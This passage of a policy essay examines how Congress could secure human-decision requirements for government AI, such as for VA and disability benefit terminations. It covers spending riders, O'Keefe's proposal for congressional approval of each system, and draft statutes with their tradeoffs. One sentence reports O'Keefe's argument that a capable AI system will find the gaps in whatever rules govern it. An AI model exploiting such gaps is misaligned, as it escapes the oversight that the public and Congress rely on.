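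Gosar's amendment never reached a vote. The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider, and the list in the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8469* (2026) does not mark his as "Made in Order". The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8469* does not include it among the floor amendments either. The House adopted the committee's terms by 214 votes to 208 on 13 May. Two days later it passed the funding bill by 400 votes to 15, according to Ripon Advance's *Calvert provisions included in military funding bill support VA improvements*.

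Even if the House had adopted the limit, it would not yet be in force. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that by late November the Senate had passed none of the twelve annual funding bills, and a stopgap law was funding agencies until 11 December. Patty Murray, who is set to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another short stopgap so that the new Democratic majorities can shape the final bills. Supporters of the VA limit could try again then, though any bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

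Limits of this kind often pass as part of a bargain. Section 413 of the House bill is a human-decision requirement that bars the VA from reporting a veteran as mentally incompetent to the gun background check system unless a judge or similar authority has found the veteran dangerous. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, the senior Democrat on the bill, told the House that the provision would put veterans in harm's way, according to the Congressional Record, but she accepted it as part of a compromise that had passed the committee 58 to 0.

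Spending limits can also disable a protective rule. The House adopted an amendment by Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, that would stop the VA from spending money to enforce its directive against helping veterans join state marijuana programmes. The directive would remain but have no effect. The House had adopted the same amendment to the previous year's bill, and Mast had to offer it again. A similar provision could bar the disability agency from paying officers to review terminations, so people who rely on a permanent statute need to read the funding bills every year.

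Congress can also hold back part of a budget. The Senate committee's version would withhold a quarter of the 2027 money for the VA's electronic health records, about $1.03 billion, until the department reports on costs and patient harm (MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization*). Similarly, Congress could withhold money for claims software until the agency lists every benefit that ended without an officer's decision. This is weaker than a ban because an agency can get the money by filing the report.

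### Approval by Congress before an agency uses AI

Another approach would require congressional approval of particular AI systems. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) argues that Congress cannot write rules in advance for every choice in building a government AI system, and that a capable system will find the gaps in whatever rules exist. Judging one specific system is easier. He compares this approval to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, he argues, their design will matter at least as much as who leads the department.

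Under his proposal Congress would ban AI by default in a set of "Protected Use Cases", for which he suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of it, with its safeguards, test results and permitted users, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to allow it. An approval could expire after a set time, and a breach of its conditions could cancel it. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

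The default ban would require the president, rather than a system's opponents, to win votes in Congress. At present, opponents of a system the president wants need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Under O'Keefe's plan, the president would need a majority in the House and usually 60 senators to approve each system. Congress would still have to enact the original ban, which a president could veto.

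O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical knowledge, and that the requirement could weaken the government's capacity to act. He proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, and would approve narrow AI and all testing in advance. The objection remains serious, because a Congress that finishes its annual budget late may take years to approve a system. Software also changes quickly, so each approval would have to specify which updates the agency could make without returning to Congress.

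O'Keefe's plan would not require a person to decide anything, and it would exempt many agencies entirely. Benefits are not among the areas he suggests for it. Congress could still use the same method for the disability rule by requiring a new statute before any program may end benefits without an officer's decision.

The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (H.R. 9125), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would let agencies regulate algorithms that are likely to contribute to violations of the laws they enforce. An agency might use that power to require human review, but the bill does not oblige it to. The bill's definition of the software it covers is worth copying. It includes software that makes a decision and software that assists with one, if the software can alter the outcome.

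### One rule in three drafts

The disability rule could take any of these forms:

- **Memorandum:** "Agencies shall ensure that an officer decides before a disability benefit ends. An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive this requirement. This memorandum creates no rights enforceable at law."
- **Statute with a waiver:** "No disability benefit may be ended without an officer's decision. The head of the agency may waive this section for up to one year, and may renew the waiver, if it would delay payments. The head of the agency shall notify Congress within 30 days."
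- **Statute that voids the decision:** "No disability benefit may be ended without the decision of an officer, who must be a human being and may not delegate it. A termination made otherwise has no effect, and nobody may ratify it. The agency shall continue payment until an officer decides, and the claimant may sue the agency for any amount unpaid."

| | Memorandum | Statute with a waiver | Statute that voids the decision |
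|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repeal it | The budget director or the president | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | The same as for the statute with a waiver |
| How fast | A day | Usually months or years; weeks if Congress adds the repeal to an urgent funding bill | The same as for the statute with a waiver |
| Who can suspend it without repeal | The Chief AI Officer, in a day | The head of the agency, in a day | Congress, through a spending limit |
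| Who can sue | Nobody under the memorandum | The claimant, unless a waiver covers her case | The claimant |
| What she wins | Nothing | Probably a new decision, which may be the same | Her payments until an officer decides |

The two statutes are equally hard to repeal, but an agency with a permanent backlog could suspend the first nearly as easily as it could suspend the memorandum. The agency could still evade the stricter statute by calling a termination a "suspension", so the drafter should extend the rule to any act that stops or reduces payment.

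### The case against a rule that lasts

A durable rule could prevent the government from adopting a better method. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, found that statistical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than human experts. Officials also disagree with one another. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same court.

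Members of Congress have made this case for veterans' claims. In June 2024 David Schweikert, another Arizona Republican, argued in the House that AI could decide claims with great accuracy and that "getting the technology right is moral" as well as cheaper (Congressional Record (2024)). Wasserman Schultz supported his amendment, and nobody in the exchange opposed it. Results since then have been less clear. According to Robles, Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat, said in July 2026 that some VA employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims tools.

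Suppose an agency ends 100,000 people's benefits a year, and 10% of those decisions are wrong when officers make them, compared with 6% if a program made them. Requiring officers to decide would then cause 4,000 more people a year to lose their benefits by mistake. That is a serious harm to accept for protection against a political abuse that may never occur.

The drafter can prevent many wrongful terminations by letting the program block a termination that an officer has approved, so that a benefit ends only if both agree. It would also mean paying more people who no longer qualified, so the burden of the rule would fall on the agency's budget instead of on claimants.

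Later majorities also have a legitimate interest in being able to change the rule. Legislators in 2026 cannot know what software will do in 2040, and a rule that is hard to repeal makes their successors live with their guess. Thomas Jefferson thought in 1789 that every law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind another. James Madison replied that this would unsettle property and set off struggles whenever laws were about to expire. An ordinary statute is a reasonable middle course, since it lasts until a later Congress votes to change it, but the Senate's 60-vote practice and the president's veto can keep a mistaken rule in force for a long time.

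Rigidity can also weaken a rule in practice. Officials who think a requirement is pointless will look for ways around it, and may treat it as a formality even when it matters. Some scholars of American regulation argue that when courts and Congress made rule-making slower, agencies turned to informal guidance that got less scrutiny, though others have found little evidence that this was common. An agency with an impossible workload may do better to ask openly for a limited exception than to have officers approve hundreds of cases a day.

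Supporters can partly address this with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset forces a debate, but it also lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, had a ten-year sunset. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September. A human-decision requirement with a sunset would face the same risk, and a president who disliked the rule could veto its renewal.

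A review clause is safer because the rule stays in force while somebody examines it. H.R. 9125 would make agencies review each of their rules on algorithms within three years and at least every five years after that, and repeal or amend any that no longer fit. That suits rules an agency imposes on others, but a rule that binds the agency itself needs an outside reviewer, such as the Government Accountability Office, and only Congress should be able to repeal it. Congress may ignore the review, as it does many reports, but members who want to change the rule would have evidence to cite.

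Sunset clauses are better suited to the exceptions than to the requirement itself. A waiver with a sunset clause ends unless Congress renews it, and the officer's decision is then required again.

A useful review also needs data on how the software compares with officers, which the agency cannot collect if the law forbids all use of the software. Schweikert had wanted to test AI on VA claims before moving it to other parts of government, according to the account on GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents. The disability statute could allow a test in which the program judges a random sample of cases, but officers don't see its answers and payments aren't affected. The reviewer could then compare both sets of decisions with the results of later appeals, and with an independent check of cases that nobody appealed.
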